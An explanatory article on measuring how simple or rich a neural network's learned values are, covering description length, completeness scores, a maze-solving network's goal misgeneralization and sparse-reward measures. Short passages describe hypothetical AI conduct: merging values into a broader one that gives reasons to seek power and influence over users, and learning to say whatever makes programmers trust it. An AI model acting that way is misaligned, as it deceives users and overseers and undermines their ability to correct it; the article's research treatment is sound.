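# Measuring how complex a neural network's learned values are

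## What simple or rich values would mean in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure shows the network examples, or lets it act and scores the results, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance. The trained network usually favours some things over others. For example, a network trained on mazes heads for certain squares. A language model is a network trained to continue text, and usually trained further to give answers that people approve of. When a user describes a dilemma, it tends to recommend some courses of action over others.

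A value is a stable tendency of a system to favour some outcomes, acts or answers over others, whatever produces that tendency inside. This definition is deliberately broad so that it covers both simple and rich values. A value judgment is a single observable choice or rating from which an observer infers values. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo defines values more narrowly as concepts that an agent considers desirable for their own sake, as opposed to strategies, which it drops once they stop being useful. He also doubts that anyone can sort motivations cleanly into those two categories, which is a good reason to start measuring with the broader definition.

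Some arguments about advanced AI depend on whether trained networks end up with a few simple values or many context-dependent ones. Testing either claim requires defining "simple" and establishing whether networks have values that can be measured.

### Whether language models have values at all

Even the thin definition requires values to be stable, and people disagree about whether language models meet that requirement. Sceptics see a text generator that can play any number of characters, none of which is the real one. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, argued in 2025 that larger models have coherent preferences, because a single utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes) fits their choices well.

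In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a good fit to a fixed set of choices is easy to achieve. They made each option better or worse in small steps and checked whether a model's preference for it rose or fell to match. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A once A has improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 kept the right order in 41% of these seven-step sequences when it answered at once, and in 59% when it reasoned first. Because one reversal anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, a model choosing at random would almost never pass. A score of 41% is therefore well above chance, though still far from coherent.

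Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, conclude that they do. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. The models clustered together, and most were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Yet when asked to predict the emoji in a tweet, an odd proxy for values, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to over half of the questions across five identical runs. Zhang and colleagues describe this inconsistency as variation around a fixed centre.

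The two results conflict less than they appear to, because an average over thousands of answers can be very stable while single answers vary. Zhang and colleagues tested where the average lies, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether particular choices are consistent with each other. A reasonable reading is that current models have values in the thin sense, to a degree, with a good deal of noise. Any measure of how complex those values are has to separate complexity from noise, and this is a large part of the work.

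### Four senses of complexity

In the most obvious sense, a network's values are simple if it has few of them and rich if it has many. Values are hard to count directly because it is unclear whether, for example, honesty toward friends and honesty toward strangers are one value or two. Researchers can instead count factors, which are features of a situation that change the network's choice when everything else stays the same.

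Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest rule that reproduces a system's judgments. That rule is very short for a system that always picks the cheaper option and long for one whose choices follow a tax code, even if someone describes "obeying the code" as its only value.

The judgments also depend on context. Some of this dependence is reasonable, since most people think lying to a murderer differs from lying to a customer. Dependence on language or answer length is harder to defend. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested whether scores for moral concerns such as care and fairness predicted models' decisions in several languages. Few links held up, and those that did differed between languages. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared value preferences inferred from short answers with those inferred from long arguments. In models that had only learned to continue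 text, the two sets of preferences barely correlated.

Finally, a network's values can be simple or rich in how many separate representations encode them. The network might make every choice using a single internal score for how good each option is, or it might use one mechanism for cruelty and another for broken promises, with no shared parts.

Values can easily be simple in one sense and complex in another. Suppose a chatbot has only one value, which is to favour whichever answer the person asking would approve of. By number of values, it is as simple as a system can be, but its judgments depend enormously on context, because a change of audience can flip any of them. The length of its rule depends on what the reader already knows. "Say what the listener would approve of" is enough for somebody who can predict approval, but for somebody who can't, the full rule would amount to a survey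 of human moral opinion. Internally, the network could use one approval score or a thousand separate habits of agreement.

Values can also be independent of context but take a long description. Suppose a network has memorized an arbitrary ranking of 500 objects and applies it regardless of wording, language or audience. Its values don't depend on context at all, but the shortest description of such a ranking runs to roughly 3,800 bits. A study that measured only context-dependence would wrongly report that the network has simple values, and one that measured only rule length would make them look too complex.

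### What hangs on the answer

Ngo worries about what he calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader values. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, where someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions about promises, fairness and cruelty and ends up caring mainly about total welfare, treating the old intuitions as rules of thumb. He suggests that an AI that values appearing trustworthy and connecting emotionally with users might merge these values into a broader one, gaining influence over people. The original values would have been fairly harmless, but the broader one gives the AI a reason to seek power in almost any situation.

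In Ngo's account, simplicity favours the merger, while conservatism, his term for preserving existing values, works against it. He expects early general AI systems to be more conservative than people, partly because human brains have tighter limits on size and data. He is therefore sceptical of the old scenario in which an AI ends up valuing only some extremely simple molecular shape.

A commenter on the post asked why any agent would replace its values with a simpler one. If it cares about X, Y and Z, the commenter argued, then a single value W that generates all three is at most a useful shortcut, to be checked against the originals now and then. Ngo replied that separate values don't determine what to do when they conflict, and that a capable mind will notice this gap and repair it. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could instead repair it by adding an exception ("in this situation,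 X beats Y"), much as chess experts add exceptions to the maxims they learned as beginners. The main disagreement seems to be over which repair an agent would make. Since exceptions make the rule longer and mergers make it shorter, one could in principle watch a network during training to see which happens. Ngo acknowledges that the idea is very speculative.

A merger of an agent's values would also be easy to miss, because the agent may still act on the old values as means to the new end. A count of its values based on behaviour in familiar situations might therefore not change.

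Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human beings, starts from the idea that people have many values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as deciding to visit or telling the joke, making them likelier in similar settings. The result is a shard, an influence on decisions that switches on in particular contexts. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) extends this account to any neural network trained by reward. Reward is a crude signal that strengthens everything active shortly beforehand, so the network learns many rough stand-ins for whatever caused the reward. Simple shards then chain together into larger ones, which can bargain with or block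 each other. Udell uses this to explain why a student turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming an egotist.

If this is right, a test in one setting reveals little about a setting where other shards are active. Udell also drew the hopeful conclusion that partial success in training would be worth something, since a few humane shards among many strange ones would still influence the system's behavior. He thought the theory would probably fail, but that its rivals had little support either. The first serious search for shards in an artificial system used the maze-solving network.

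In *Shard Theory*, Udell treats shards as the form a utility function takes in an agent too small to hold a whole one, so on this view a well-fitting utility function doesn't count against shards. If the shards bargained perfectly, the collection would behave roughly as if it maximized a blend of their values. Ngo finds shards broadly consistent with his own view and complains only that discussions of them overlook how bargaining could leave some shards with almost no power. A network could therefore have many values halfway through training and few at the end, and both camps could cite it as evidence.

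In *Complexity of value* (last edited in 2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky instead considers the values that people would want an AI to have, and argues that they have no short description. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Attempts to reduce one item to another tend to fail once the optimizer becomes powerful. A mild happiness-maximizer might grant people freedom because freedom makes them a bit happier, but a powerful one would find something more efficient, such as vast numbers of brains held at maximum pleasure. Yudkowsky adds that the description is fragile, so 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might secure none of the value rather than 95% of it.

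His general argument for incompressibility is that most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. That is true of random strings, but evolution and culture did not produce human values at random, so the argument is weaker evidence than the failed reductions. He concedes that a tiny program might, in principle, pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until something like humanity appeared. He excludes it because it would need absurd amounts of computing and would create and discard billions of thinking beings.

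The three claims can all be true, which would be troubling. Training would produce many values, these would merge into a few, and those few would leave out most of Frankena's list. Yudkowsky also warns that an AI which seems to produce correct moral answers from nowhere has more likely learned to say what makes its programmers trust it. Like the approval-seeking chatbot described earlier, such an AI would make judgments that look as rich as those of the people it imitates.

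### Description length

The length of a rule becomes a usable quantity through the minimum description length principle, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, builds on one observation: any regularity in data makes it possible to write the data down more briefly. A sequence that repeats 0001 for 10,000 digits fits in a one-line program. A sequence of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. To compare candidate rules, one adds up two costs:

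$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{judgments} \mid \text{rule})$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule. The second is the number of bits needed to recover the actual judgments from the rule, and most of these bits correct the rule's mistakes. If the rule gives a judgment probability $p$, recovering that judgment takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so less probable judgments take more bits.

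Suppose a researcher writes two lists of principles to explain a model's yes-or-no judgments. The first has five principles, takes 500 bits to write down, and predicts 90% of the judgments. The second has fifty principles, takes 5,000 bits, and predicts 97%. With the short list, encoding a judgment takes 0.15 bits when the prediction is correct and 3.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average of $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.469$ bits per judgment. The same calculation for the long list gives 0.194 bits.

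| | Bits for the rule | Bits per judgment | Total, 10,000 judgments | Total, 100,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, yes and no equally common | 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Five principles | 500 | 0.469 | about 5,190 | about 47,400 |
| Fifty principles | 5,000 | 0.194 | about 6,940 | about 24,400 |

The short list gives the smaller total description length at 10,000 judgments but a much larger one at 100,000. The longer list takes 4,500 more bits to state but saves bits on each judgment, so the totals are equal at $4{,}500 / (0.469 - 0.194)$, or about 16,400 judgments. The last two columns describe the same model and differ only in how many questions the investigator asked. Whether "five principles are enough" therefore depends partly on the size of the data set, and a comparison of two networks means little unless both have answered the same number of questions.

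The number of bits needed to state a principle depends on the language used. The example assumes 100 bits for each principle. In a language with short words for the right moral concepts, a principle might take only 20 bits, which would lower the crossover to about 3,300 judgments. Grünwald treats this as a serious problem for the simple two-part version of the method, because the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, which can make the choice between hypotheses arbitrary. The invariance theorem is a partial remedy. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, however long the data. The constant stops mattering with enough data, but in a typical study, with a few thousand judgments, it can easily be large enough to change the result.

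The difficulty is greater for values, because people write principles in English. "Be fair" is only seven characters long, but it works only because the reader supplies everything it leaves out. Ngo argues that something similar is true of a network, where a value's simplicity depends on the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same reader as well as the same language.

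Researchers also cannot be sure they have found the shortest rule. Grünwald notes that no program can return the shortest description of every data set. A measured length is therefore only an upper limit, and someone may later find a shorter rule.

### Baseline, ceiling and completeness

If a model answers some questions at random, no rule can predict those answers, so each one adds to the description length. A noisy model with simple values can therefore look just like a consistent model with rich ones. Raw accuracy has the same problem. Whether 81% is a good score depends on what simple guessing would score and what a perfect predictor could score.

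The lazy guess is the baseline: the accuracy of a predictor that ignores the situation, for instance by always giving the commoner answer. The ceiling is the best accuracy any predictor could reach, given the randomness in the system's own answers. Completeness is the share of the distance between them that a rule covers:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{rule} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

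The measure comes from economics. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) states it in terms of errors, but the ratio is the same for accuracies.

Suppose a model answers yes to 60% of a set of dilemmas and, when asked the same dilemma many times, gives its usual answer 90% of the time. The baseline is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, so a rule with 81% accuracy is $(81 - 60)/(90 - 60) = 70\%$ complete. If the model had said yes to 78% of the dilemmas, the same accuracy would make the rule only 25% complete. Two runs of this model agree only 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so using their agreement rate as the ceiling would overstate the rule's completeness as 95%.

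Fudenberg and colleagues show how much the correction can matter. They used 8,906 answers from 179 students, who each put a cash value on 50 lotteries. Expected utility theory, the standard textbook model, had a mean squared error of 99.67, against 103.81 for the crude assumption that people value a lottery at its average payout. Cumulative prospect theory, which allows for people distorting probabilities, had an error of 67.38. The best possible predictor, a lookup table holding the average answer for each lottery, had an error of 65.58, so prospect theory was 95% complete and expected utility theory 11%. Nearly all of prospect theory's remaining error came from disagreement among the students, which no theory of lotteries alone could have predicted.

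A lookup table needs many answers to each question. Collecting them from students is a burden, but researchers can ask a language model the same question repeatedly.

Completeness depends on both the rule and the data set. The same model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one collection of games and 97% complete on another, whose games were chosen because each had one move that was clearly much better than the others. A set of easy moral dilemmas would inflate a rule's completeness in the same way. The ceiling also depends on what information the predictor receives. If a neural network tends to favor whichever option comes first, but the investigator leaves the order out of the data, this systematic preference will be counted as noise.

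A high completeness score also doesn't show that a rule is simple. The lookup table is 100% complete by construction and explains nothing. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how many conceivable patterns of behaviour a theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) addresses a related weakness. Completeness scores only the best-fitting version of a theory, so a theory that permits almost any prediction isn't penalised for the bad ones. The paper proposes scoring the whole range of predictions a theory allows. Written principles are more prone to this problem than most theories, because a principle like "respect people's autonomy" can be read to fit nearly every data set.

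### Terms for looking inside

The discussion so far has considered only a network's judgments, which can look the same whether they come from one internal score or a thousand separate habits. To tell these apart, researchers study the network's activations. An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input. A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies, such as how harmful a described act is. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict such a property from activations, and its weights define a direction. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to see whether the output changes.

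If one direction in a model's activations predicts its verdicts on cruelty, cheating and disloyalty, that is some evidence for a shared representation, whereas needing a separate direction for each is some evidence for several. A probe can also pick up information that the network computes but never uses, so steering along a direction is a better test of whether it affects the verdicts. The size of the steering change still matters, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter what the network does.

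## Counting the factors behind a maze-solving network's choices

A maze-solving network is a convenient place to start counting factors because it faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and a computer can generate as many new mazes as needed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for maze features that predict whether a network heads for a piece of cheese or for a corner. Alex Turner, who had co-proposed shard theory, supervised the project, which appears to be the first direct attempt to count the factors behind a trained network's choices.

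### The network and the fork in the maze

Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that keep their skills in a new setting but use them to pursue something other than what their training rewarded. They trained fifteen maze-solvers that differed only in where the cheese could appear during training. For one network it was always in the top-right square, for another anywhere in the top-right 2×2 area, and so on up to 15×15. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode, and nothing else earned points. The network trained with cheese only in the top-right square learned to go there and ignored cheese placed elsewhere.

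Mini and colleagues focused on the 5×5 network, which has 3.5 million weights and no memory. At each step it receives a 64×64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for five actions (four moves and standing still). By the end of training, such a network reaches the cheese in almost every episode. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, this network reached it about 70% of the time. In the other mazes it usually ended up towards the top right.

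The mazes contain no loops, so only one shortest path joins any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and its path to the cheese usually overlaps at first with its path to the corner. The two paths split at what the team called the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the mouse's route doesn't show what the network favours. In the remaining mazes, each run gives one value judgment, which is whether the mouse gets the cheese.

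### From eleven candidate features to three

After watching videos of the network, the team suspected that its choices were affected by how close the decision square was to the cheese and to the corner, and by how close the cheese was to the corner. Each of these three distances can be measured in a straight line or in steps along the path, and "the corner" can mean the top-right square or the whole 5×5 area.

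To find out which versions mattered, the team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)}}$$

A negative weight $b$ on a distance means that the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as that distance grows. With L1 regularization, the fitting procedure minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, $\lambda(|b_1| + |b_2| + \dots)$. A feature gets a weight of exactly zero if any other weight would add more to the penalty than it removes from the prediction error. The penalty is a little like the part of a description length that counts the bits needed to state a rule, except that it measures the size of the weights.

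The team first fitted a regression on 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000. Four features were enough to predict the outcome with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese". As expected, the weights were negative for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese (−0.623), the number of steps between them (−1.084), and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner (−2.786). The weight for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 area was +1.326. The team had expected this weight to be negative too, because a mouse far from the training area is in a less familiar situation, and said it was confused by the result.

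A reader warned the team about collinearity, where some features carry nearly the same information. If two distances always rise and fall by the same amount, weights of −1 and −1 give the same predictions as −3 and +1. The data then determine only the sum of the weights, so even the sign of an individual weight can be arbitrary. This was a risk here because the straight-line distance and the step count from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886.

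The team therefore ran a more careful analysis on 10,000 new runs, of which 5,239 had a decision square. The baseline guess scored 71.4%. The team ran a separate regression on each of eleven candidate features, and six beat the baseline. The best feature, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 area, scored 77.5%. The other five scored slightly below the baseline, and four of them were distances from the decision square to the corner.

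The six remaining features were highly collinear. The usual diagnostic is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of one feature's variation that the other features predict. Statisticians often start to worry when it reaches around 4. For the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner it was 108, which means that the other five features predicted about 99% of that distance's variation. This is unsurprising, because one of those five was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5×5 area.

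Mini and colleagues then put all six features into one L1-regularized regression and repeated it on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only three features had weights that kept the same sign in every split: the cheese's straight-line distance to the top-right square (−2.522), the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese (−1.200), and the straight-line distance between those two (−0.523). The paper prints the last weight without a minus sign, which is almost certainly a typo because its argument depends on the weight being negative. The table shows how well different sets of features perform.

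| Features in the regression | Accuracy | Share of the distance from 71.4% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| All six survivors | 84.1% | 44% |
| The three with stable signs | 82.4% | 38% |
| Cheese to corner (straight line), decision square to cheese (straight line) | 81.9% | 37% |
| Cheese to corner (straight line), decision square to cheese (steps) | 81.7% | 36% |
| Decision square to cheese (straight line and steps) | 75.9% | 16% |
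| Cheese to corner (straight line) | 77.3% | 21% |

Most of the predictive power comes from the cheese's distance to the corner and one measure of its distance from the decision square. Including both measures of distance from the decision square adds only about half a percentage point.

### Which influences are real

With a maze editor, the team could change one feature while keeping everything else fixed, which a regression on random mazes can only approximate. When they lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the network became reliably less likely to step toward the cheese. In another pair of mazes, the mouse made a four-square detour for cheese near the top right but not a two-square detour for cheese near the start.

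Both kinds of evidence made the team confident that the network's choices depended on the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner and on the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. They had only weak evidence for a third influence, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Mazes that vary only this distance are hard to build, and dropping it did not reduce accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Turner later regretted emphasizing it so much in the summary of the initial findings. The paper's main text still says that visual closeness to the cheese activates pursuit of it, but the appendix is more cautious.

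Results from other networks support this caution. Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on the thirteen networks trained with cheese areas from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights on the two well-supported distances were negative in all thirteen networks, but the weight on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese was zero in three and positive in one.

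The team dismissed the puzzling positive weight on the decision square's distance to the corner as a statistical artifact. That may have been too quick. One reader pointed out that a longer walk to the corner should make the corner less attractive, and so make the cheese more likely, which is the sign the regression found. The geometry of the mazes also helps here. Without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner must pass through the decision square, so

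$$\text{steps(cheese, corner)} = \text{steps(cheese, decision)} + \text{steps(decision, corner)}$$

In the six-feature regression, the steps from cheese to corner had a weight of +1.142, and the team counted this sign flip as evidence that the feature meant nothing. But the regression also included the steps from decision square to cheese. With those held fixed, the path from cheese to corner can be longer only if the path from decision square to corner is longer. The positive weight therefore fits a simple explanation, that the network trades one destination off against the other. Collinearity could still have produced the weight, and lengthening only the corner branch in the maze editor would be a good way to test this.

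### How much of the behaviour the factors cover

The initial regression covers $(83.3 - 69.1)/(100 - 69.1)$, or about 46%, of the distance from the baseline to perfect prediction. This understates its completeness, because the true ceiling is below 100%. The program running the network samples each action from the probabilities the network outputs, so two runs in the same maze can end differently. Over 100 test mazes, the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square was only 0.81.

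If $p$ is the chance that the mouse gets the cheese in a given maze, guessing the more likely outcome is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, and the ceiling is the average of that probability over all mazes. If the ceiling were 90%, the four features would be 68% complete. The team recorded only one run per maze, so those data aren't enough to calculate the ceiling, but it would be easy to estimate by running each maze about twenty times or by calculating $p$ from the network's output probabilities. Langosco and colleagues trained one of these networks in about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and running it takes far less computation, so this is one of the more feasible measurements in the field.

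Using "got the cheese" as the outcome causes a subtler problem. A long path gives the mouse more chances to wander off, so some of the effect of step count could come from accumulated random moves rather than the network's preference at the fork. The team knew this, so in the maze-editing experiments they used the probability of the first step toward the cheese instead.

### Could a simple utility function do the same?

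Two or three factors need not mean two or three values. Perhaps the network has one fixed value for the cheese, another for the corner, and a preference for getting things sooner. Write $V_c$ and $V_k$ for the two values, $n_c$ and $n_k$ for the steps to each place, and $\gamma$ for the discount per step. Such an agent goes for the cheese when

$$\gamma^{n_c} V_c > \gamma^{n_k} V_k$$

This rule uses only step counts, so the agent should make the same choice in any two mazes with the same step counts, regardless of how the paths bend or where the cheese is on the screen. The team argued that simple utility functions of this kind therefore can't explain the effects of straight-line distance. The argument doesn't depend on the weakly supported feature, because the feature with the strongest effect, the cheese's distance to the corner, is also a straight-line distance.

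The discount rate makes the simple account look even less likely. Langosco and colleagues trained their networks with $\gamma = 0.999$, so waiting 20 more steps for the cheese lowers its value by only 2%. Distance would barely affect the choices of an agent that had learned the training objective. But a trained network could behave as if it discounted more steeply than its training did.

The team preferred an explanation from shard theory. When the network moved toward the cheese in training, the cheese was almost always both nearby and near the corner. Its tendency to seek cheese may therefore be strongest in situations like those in which reward originally strengthened it. Before running the analysis, the team had predicted that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese would have an effect, but this effect had the weakest support.

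They also admitted that a more sophisticated utility function might fit. For example, the agent might gain value on every turn according to how close it is to the top right, gain a fixed amount for sharing a square with the cheese, discount the future, and not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. It would then expect to lose little by collecting cheese near the corner, since it could go on gaining value from the corner afterwards. The team doubted that such a model would predict individual mazes well but thought it deserved a fair test. Data from the decision square can't provide that test, because they don't show whether the network's priorities stay the same as the mouse moves. A fair test would also have to count the length of the utility function, since a function with enough special clauses could fit almost any behaviour. This is a general problem in inferring rewards from actions.

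### Wider training and stronger algorithms

One critic thought researchers could learn little about smarter agents from such a weak network. The critic predicted that a better learning algorithm or slightly broader training would remove the mixture of influences and produce an agent that only sought cheese. For example, the critic gave even odds that DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, would get the cheese in over 90% of test mazes.

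A member of the team replied that the network was already very good at the task it had trained on, and that the most capable AI systems had improved mainly through more data and parameters rather than cleverer reinforcement learning. The team member would have been somewhat surprised by a score above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%, but the exchange did not lead to an experiment.

The data on broader training mostly support the critic. Langosco and colleagues found that networks trained with larger cheese areas did better when the cheese could be anywhere, though the networks kept using location as a stand-in until the area was quite large. The critic had guessed that the 15×15 network would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, and the team member called this a nice prediction, though a few videos still showed that network missing the cheese. But a 15×15 area covers the whole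 of many smaller mazes, so this network had to generalize much less. The team member also agreed that scattering the training cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze might well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

A similar pattern appears in CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which the coin is normally at the far right and trained agents tend to run right whether or not the coin is there. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a different algorithm also learned to go for the coin, but it kept learning on the test levels, without rewards, so the result is weaker evidence about algorithms that don't train on those levels.

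The objection doesn't change the count for the 5×5 network, but it limits how far the result generalizes to other networks. The networks trained on 1×1 and 2×2 areas never pursued cheese outside the top-right region, while the 15×15 network nearly always did, so both behaved simply, though in different ways. The rich mixture of factors appears in between, where training gave some evidence that cheese matters more than location but not enough to settle it. Many real training environments probably leave similar ambiguity, so the middle case is relevant to them.

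Researchers have since used the task mainly to study how to prevent goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt it under the name Cheese in the Corner to test a training method. The new version places blocks at random instead of carving a maze without loops, so there can be several shortest paths to the cheese. Anyone repeating the regressions on this version would need to redefine the decision square.

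### Inside the network, and how far the cheese's pull reaches

Mini and colleagues also looked at the network's activations. About halfway through the network, these form 128 channels, which are 16×16 grids laid out roughly like the maze. In eleven of them, the high values visibly follow the cheese. The team replaced the values in these eleven channels with values from another maze. This changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting a single activation in one channel to a high value often drew the mouse to the matching spot. Moving the real cheese there drew the mouse more often, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the team didn't find.

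The network therefore has at least eleven partly redundant representations of one feature of the maze, the position of the cheese. The number of factors and the number of internal parts can differ greatly, even in a network this small. It is also unclear whether the channels are part of a value. One reader suggested that they only record where the cheese is, as a belief would. Peli Grietzer, who ran the statistics, replied that different channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

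A 2024 follow-up by another researcher tested whether cheese attracts the mouse only from nearby, using the same network in a maze with no inner walls. Without cheese, the network steered clearly toward the top right only near edges and corners, and its movements in the middle looked arbitrary. Adding cheese changed the network's behaviour markedly near the cheese and hardly at all far away. Yet wherever the mouse stood, linear probes could detect from the activations whether the maze contained cheese, with perfect accuracy in most layers.

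That fits the idea of an influence that is active only in some contexts, but an empty maze is very unlike anything in the network's training, so the behaviour there may not carry over to ordinary mazes. And without walls, straight-line distance and step count rise and fall almost together, so the experiment can't show which of them limits the cheese's influence. These two features were also hard to separate in the regressions.

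### What a factor count misses

All eleven candidates were distances or positions, because the team chose factors they had noticed in the videos. They didn't test the number of turns on the way to the cheese, dead ends near the fork or the colour of the walls, any of which might matter. Training a second, flexible network to predict the outcome from the picture of the maze would give some idea of how much the list leaves out. If it scored far above 84%, there would be more factors to find, or combinations of known factors that a weighted sum can't express.

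A regression that records only whether the mouse got the cheese also can't distinguish among the other places the mouse might end up. In some mazes, the mouse settles well below the top-right area and away from the cheese. The team first dismissed these cases as exceptions but later concluded that the network had more than two goals.

A count can also be too high, because several features may measure the same influence. Two of the six features that beat the baseline were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, measured once to a square and once to the area around it. Discarding features whose signs flip removes some duplicates, but it can also remove a real influence, and may have done so with the length of the walk to the corner. The straight-line distance and the step count from the decision square to the cheese both kept their signs, yet dropping either one lowered accuracy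 by less than a percentage point. The regression found three factors if these two are separate influences, and two if they are the same one.

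## Finding the simplest reward function that explains a policy

A list of the factors that influence a network's choices doesn't show which goal, if any, would produce those choices. One proposal is to measure the goal's complexity by finding the simplest reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. The behaviour is described by a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every state. A maze-solver's goal is simple if a reward on one square explains everything it does, and complex if the explanation needs a different number for each of fifty squares.

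### Sparse rewards and dense ones

This proposal needs a way to measure how simple a reward function is. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), a project that Ngo mentored, uses sparsity. A sparse reward function puts rewards on only a few transitions (moves from one state to another), so it is usually shorter to write down. In a world with 40 transitions, it takes about 13 bits to state a single 8-bit reward and identify its transition, while a separate 8-bit reward for every transition takes 320 bits.

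Xu and Rivera compare different ways of generating policies. Uniform reward sampling gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1 and then takes an optimal policy for those rewards. Sparse sampling does the same with only $k$ randomly chosen transitions and leaves the rest at or near zero. The measure is the ratio of the policy's probability under the two:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{rewards on } k \text{ transitions})}{P(\pi \mid \text{rewards on all transitions})}$$

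A ratio above 1 means sparse rewards produce the policy more often than dense ones. They also compare both kinds of policy with policies picked entirely at random, to test whether a policy looks optimal for any reward function.

A corridor of three squares, A, B and C, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring square, so it has two options at each end and three in the middle, which makes 12 possible policies. To keep the arithmetic short, each square has a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent halves the value of a reward for every step it waits.

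| Policy | Fewest rewarded squares that explain it | Chance if all three squares have rewards | Chance if one square has a reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always head for A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Always head for B | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Always head for C | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| Go from B to A, but stay at A or C | 2 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from B to C, but stay at A or C | 2 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |

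The other seven policies are optimal only if two or more squares have exactly equal rewards, which almost never happens with random numbers. The policy in the fourth row requires A to have the largest reward, as it does a third of the time. An agent at C chooses between staying and walking past B to reach A. Staying is better if C's reward is above the average of the other two, which is true in a quarter of those cases, so this policy is optimal 1/12 of the time. Rewarding only one square could not produce this policy, because an agent rewarded only at A would leave C.

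Sparse rewards are therefore more likely than dense ones to produce policies that pass through states with no reward to reach a distant one that has it. The ratio measures how strongly a policy suggests a sparse reward, which is not quite the same as how simple the policy is to explain. A single reward can explain heading for B, but that policy's ratio is only 1 because B is next to every other state, so dense rewards often produce the same policy. The ratio also depends on the assumed discount. If a reward keeps 90% of its value per step instead of half, the fourth policy's probability under dense rewards falls from 1/12 to 1/60.

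A reward function can also be simple without being sparse. For example, a reward of 1 for every white square on a chessboard covers half the board but takes only a few words to state. Xu and Rivera suggest replacing sparsity with some measure of how far the reward function can be compressed, and defining rewards over human concepts instead of raw states.

### What the tests found

Nobody can list every reward function for a realistic environment, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train the classifier to predict which method produced each one. If the classifier gives a policy probability $q$ of coming from the first method, the ratio is $q/(1-q)$. In the corridor, an ideal classifier distinguishing policies produced by dense rewards from random policies would give "always head for A" a 3/4 probability of coming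 from a reward. The ratio is then 3, which matches 1/4 divided by 1/12.

Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small random worlds, each with ten states and four actions. They could tell optimal policies from random ones to some extent. The best clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. But they found their classifiers and features insufficient for telling sparse rewards from uniform ones, which is the comparison that bears on simplicity.

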